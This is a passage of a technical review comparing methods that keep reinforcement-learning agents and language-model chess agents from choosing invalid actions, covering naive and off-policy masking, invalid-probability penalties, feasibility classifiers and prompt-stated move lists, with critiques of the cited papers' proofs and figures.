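Huang and Ontañón also found that the KL divergence between successive policies was much higher with naive masking than with any other method. They warn that such large policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. But the measurement may be partly an artefact. If the program stored each action's masked probability when sampling and later compared it with the unmasked one, the measured divergence would be −log v(s) before the policy had changed, where v(s) is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to valid actions. That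 is about 5.7 for an untrained network choosing among 576 squares, two of them valid. Huang and Ontañón don't specify which probability their program stored.

### Training the unmasked policy from masked play

*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* tries to explain why naive masking works. It credits Huang and Ontañón with showing that naive agents can outperform standard ones after the mask is removed. Their results table, however, covers naive agents only with the mask on, so the paper had to include its own test with the mask removed.

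Its theoretical argument starts from an objective with two parts, the masked policy's expected return and a penalty on the probability that the unmasked policy gives to invalid actions:

$$J(\pi^m_\theta) - c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(1 - v(s_t)\big)\right].$$

If $c$ equals $\hat{A}_t / v(s_t)$ at each step, the paper's derived gradient equals the naive gradient. The paper concludes that naive masking is a valid method that optimises the masked and unmasked policies together, and names it composite objective invalid action masking (CO-IAM).

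The proof's algebra is correct, but its conclusion is too strong. The coefficient $c$ has the same sign as the advantage, so after an action with negative advantage, the "penalty" rewards putting probability on invalid actions. With exact advantages, $c$ averages to zero. The second part of the objective also isn't the unmasked policy's return, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will play well without its mask.

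The paper's other method, Off-PIAM, is off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy from the actions of another. It samples from the masked policy and corrects for the difference by weighting each action by

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^m_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This correction, called importance sampling, is unbiased only if the sampling policy has some chance of taking every action the trained policy might take. A masked policy never takes invalid actions, so the correction can't account for what happens after one, although the paper describes the gradient as unbiased.

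At the first update from each batch, the ratio equals the valid mass $v(s)$ for every valid action. Without clipping, the off-policy gradient in that state is therefore the naive gradient multiplied by $v(s)$, and with exact advantages the agent would learn nothing about validity from it either. But while the valid mass is below 0.8, PPO's clipping removes the gradient from actions with negative advantages, so the extra term can only raise the valid mass. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, but it would explain why agents trained with the off-policy method learn to avoid invalid actions.

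It would also explain why training starts slowly, because PPO multiplies the gradient from good actions by the same small ratio. For an untrained network on the 24 × 24 map, that ratio is about 1/288 for the choice of unit.

The researchers tested the methods on the µRTS harvesting task with four seeds and a million steps, twice as many steps as Huang and Ontañón used. All three methods computed the entropy bonus from the masked policy, so the bonus didn't push probability towards invalid actions. The table summarises the returns described in the paper's text.

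| Method | Return with the mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking | About 34 on average | Some on the 4 × 4 map, none on the others |
| Naive masking (CO-IAM) | Almost 40; 37.2 on the 24 × 24 map | About 30 |
| Off-policy (Off-PIAM) | Almost 40 | The best of the three |

Standard masking learned fastest, after 3% to 7% of training, but its returns were unstable. The paper's conclusion says CO-IAM fails without a mask, evidently a slip for standard masking. The divergence between the off-policy method's sampling and trained policies started high and fell during training, as expected if the trained policy was putting more probability on valid actions. The paper recommends the off-policy method for most tasks and naive masking for complex ones, where naive masking seemed to explore better.

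The results for standard masking conflict with those of Huang and Ontañón, whose agents earned a return of 40 on every map with the mask and still earned 17 to 34 without it. Longer training may have let the invalid logits drift further, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower return with the mask on. The two programs probably differed in another way, so part of the gap between methods may come from an unusually weak baseline. Still, a return of about 30 without a mask is well above the 17 that Huang and Ontañón's standard agents earned on the two larger maps.

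### Penalising invalid probability directly

The problem with the sign disappears if the penalty doesn't depend on the advantage. Lassoued and colleagues propose this for factory scheduling, where an agent chooses which job to send to a machine next. They add a term to the loss that is proportional to the total invalid probability:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \lambda\big(1 - v(s)\big).$$

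A loss term can favour a higher total probability on valid actions before masking, whether the agent is winning or losing. The program can compute this term from the mask and the network's probabilities, so it applies in every state the agent visits. An invalid action penalty in the reward applies only when the agent attempts an invalid action.

The extra term in AlphaZero's full loss, −log v(s), also moves probability toward valid actions, but its gradient is larger than that of $1 - v(s)$ when the valid mass v(s) is low. The gradient of $1 - v(s)$ is $v(s)$ times that of −log v(s), so it is about 156 times weaker for an untrained chess network in a position with 30 legal moves. The difference would matter little in a scheduling problem with few invalid actions, but in chess the logarithm would be the better choice.

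Lassoued and colleagues use the term only for constraints that follow from the scheduling rules. When a machine breaks down, they apply an ordinary mask, because the breakdown comes from outside the system and the agent wouldn't benefit from learning the mask. Similarly, a game-playing network can learn that a rook can't jump over a pawn, but it can't learn a restriction that depends on something missing from its input.

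### Predicting the mask with a feasibility classifier

The methods above change the policy's scores for invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues instead train a feasibility classifier to predict the mask. The classifier has one linear unit per action and shares the network's features with the policy.

During training, the game's code supplies the true mask, which restricts the agent's choices and provides the classifier's training labels. The total loss is the PPO loss plus 10 times the classification loss. After training, the classifier's predictions can replace the true mask.

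The researchers compare two classification losses. The simpler one, focal loss, gives less weight to answers that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Their own "KL-balanced" loss also takes into account how much each prediction affects the policy. Its weight for action $a$ is

$$w_a(s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi^{\text{true}}_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{pred}}_\theta(a \mid s)\big|,$$

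where the two policies inside the logarithms use the true mask and the predicted mask. Both masks use −20 instead of minus infinity for excluded actions, which keeps the weights finite. This suits a masked agent, whose raw scores for some invalid actions are high. If the classifier wrongly allowed "descend" on bare floor, for example, the agent would probably choose it, so the loss gives that mistake a large weight.

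The program then divides the weights in each state by their sum, which removes some of their intended effect. The loss still ranks mistakes within a state by importance, but it doesn't give less weight to a state whose only mistake is trivial. For example, suppose four actions have logits of 2, 1, 3 and −1, and the third is invalid. If the classifier's only mistake is to exclude the first action, that action's weight is about 5.0 before the division and 84% of the total after it. If its only mistake is to exclude the fourth, which the agent rarely chooses, that action's weight is about 0.2 before the division and 87% of the total after it.

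### How well predicted masks work

The table gives the average returns. The first column of results is for agents trained without a mask or a classifier, and the other columns are for masked agents with a classifier.

| Network | Game | Trained without a mask | KL-balanced, true mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask | Focal, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Craftax | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |
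| Recurrent | Craftax | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Plain | Craftax | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Hybrid | Craftax-Classic | 19.2 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| Recurrent | Craftax-Classic | 19.8 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Plain | Craftax-Classic | 19.2 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 15.3 |

Predicted masks work well with the KL-balanced loss, whereas agents trained with masking alone scored about −0.9 in the corresponding test. In the small corridor task, both the KL-balanced loss and focal loss gave predicted masks that matched the true ones, with returns of 0.9 to 1.0. The choice of loss mattered much more in Craftax, where the KL-balanced loss doubled the return of the hybrid and plain agents compared with focal loss.

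Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% performance loss from working without the true mask. That figure compares the hybrid agent's score with predicted masks, 43.2, to the 43.9 of a different agent trained without a mask. The hybrid agent scores 48.8 with the true mask, so using predicted masks instead lowers its score by about 11%. The corresponding loss is about 4% for the recurrent agent and close to zero for the plain one. In an appendix, they report that the hybrid agent's performance in Craftax with predicted masks was within 5% of its performance with true masks at several settings, including the one used in the main experiment. This conflicts with the 11% loss in the main results.

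The method speeds up learning more than it improves final performance. After a billion steps in Craftax, an agent that had never had a mask performed about as well as one that trained with a true mask and then used predictions. In the corridor task, the hybrid agents with a KL-balanced classifier reached a return of 1.0 after 65% of training, compared with 84% for the unmasked agents.

The mask doesn't seem to improve the classifier itself. Another Craftax experiment compared a classifier trained alongside a masked agent with one trained alongside an unmasked agent. Both classifiers were right 99% of the time, and the two agents performed about equally well with predicted masks.

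In Craftax, a classifier that always answered "invalid" would be right 81–88% of the time. One with 99% accuracy would still put a wrong entry in the mask about once every two or three states, because there are 43 actions. In chess, a classifier with 99% accuracy would be less accurate than one that always answered "illegal".

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a classifier handles rare actions. A classifier could reject "descend" in every state and lose almost no accuracy, but its agent would never leave the first floor. Wrongly allowing an action may waste a step, but wrongly excluding one prevents the agent from taking it, however much the agent prefers it, and may leave it stuck until the prediction changes. The returns in the table are therefore better evidence than the 99% accuracy, since an agent whose mask regularly blocked essential actions would score poorly.

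### Does the classifier change the policy's features?

Training the classifier also trains the layers it shares with the policy, which could improve the policy. Zabounidis and colleagues report that, with the true mask in use, the KL-balanced loss raised the hybrid agent's return in Craftax from 45.6 to 48.8, which they attribute to better features. They write that the pattern holds for every network, but the recurrent agent's return barely changed, from 38.3 to 38.1, and the plain agent's fell from 30.4 to 28.7. That fall could be chance, given a spread of 3.2 between seeds.

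As evidence of better features, they report that the correlation between the features of valid and invalid states fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. In their appendix, the difference for "descend" is much smaller. Over the first 200 million frames, the correlation is between 0.75 and 0.85 with masking alone and between 0.65 and 0.7 with the classifier. It may have fallen further later in training. A classifier can still work when the correlation is high.

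The appendix contains more direct evidence about the policy. In states where "descend" was invalid, agents trained with masking alone gave it an unmasked probability of 0.3 to 0.5, and agents with a classifier gave it a lower probability. The classification loss doesn't train the policy's output weights, so this improvement must come through the shared features. Zabounidis and colleagues don't report how these agents play without any mask, true or predicted, which would show how much the policy itself had learned.

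### Telling a language model which moves are allowed

A language model writes its move as text, so a designer can state the mask in the prompt without enforcing it. *VAM* introduces Verbalized Action Masking, in which the prompt gives a chess position, all the legal moves and a second list of allowed moves, which may be shorter. The model has to reason about the position and then write one move from the second list between two markers. A program checks the answer, and the attempt ends with a fixed penalty if the answer is unreadable, illegal or not on the second list.

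The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. A valid answer earns a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the expected score that the chess engine Stockfish estimates after the move. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

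This normalisation makes a single violation dominate its group. Suppose one of the eight answers gets a reward of 0.6, another gets 0.4, and the other six get 0.5. The best answer then has an advantage of 2 and the worst has −2. If one of the answers worth 0.5 instead names a move outside the list and gets −1, its advantage is about −2.6, and even the legal move worth 0.4 now has a positive advantage of about 0.2. This group mainly teaches the model to choose moves from the list. If all eight answers name moves outside the list, they all get the same penalty, so the group gives no policy signal.

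The main purpose of the list is exploration. A language model often repeats the same answer to a prompt, so the eight samples may contain only a few different moves. If none of them is Stockfish's best move, the program removes the allowed moves the model just tried and asks again with the shorter list, for up to four rounds. The best move stays on the list until the model finds it. With 30 legal moves and three different moves tried in each round, the lists would have 30, 27, 24 and 21 moves.

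Under this procedure, the model can't comply just by learning the rules of chess, because a move allowed in one round may be forbidden in the next even though the position hasn't changed. The model has to read the list, and since the prompt also contains every legal move, it never has to work out legality from the board.

*VAM* measures success by chess strength. Models trained with the shrinking lists chose the right move more often on 10,000 puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and they made better moves in full games against Stockfish. On the puzzles, the smaller model trained with the lists outscored the larger one trained without them. Training on a fixed set of 100,000 positions gave better puzzle results, while training on positions from games against the engine gave better play in full games.

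Those gains don't show whether training improved compliance. The ordinary GRPO models also received the list of legal moves and a penalty for invalid answers, so the comparison tests the effect of the shrinking lists. The researchers tracked how often answers were legal and in the right format, but the paper's results don't include that rate. In full games, the model had up to three attempts to produce a legal move before it forfeited, so occasional illegal answers may have done little harm.

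### What each method leaves in the agent

The table compares the agents after training.

| Method | What the agent has learned | What it needs during play |
|---|---|---|
| Naive or off-policy masking | A policy that gives invalid actions less probability | Nothing, though it may still attempt some invalid actions |
| Feasibility classifier | A separate prediction of the mask | Code that applies the prediction |
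| Verbalized Action Masking | To choose from a stated list | An accurate list in the prompt |

Naive and off-policy masking come closest to producing an agent that avoids illegal moves without a mask. With the mask removed, the naive agents still earned about three quarters of the return that a fully masked agent can earn on the harvesting task. As with standard masked agents, some of this return could come from learning which squares are useful rather than which moves are legal. The paper doesn't report a test with the units in new places.

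A classifier gives clearer evidence that the network's features contain information about validity, because those features are its only input. The policy doesn't have to use that information, since the program can apply the predicted mask from outside. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that this separation lets people inspect the predictions, compare them with the true rules and correct particular mistakes. A raw policy score doesn't allow this, because a low score could mean either an invalid action or a bad one.

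The methods also respond differently to a change in the rules. If a chess variant banned castling, a language model that reliably followed its list of allowed moves would adapt as soon as castling was removed from the list. A classifier trained on ordinary chess would keep allowing the move, and an unmasked policy would keep trying it, until they were retrained. The language model's adaptation depends on the list being correct. Adding an illegal move to the allowed list, and removing the separate list of legal moves, would test whether the model had learned anything about legality beyond following the prompt.
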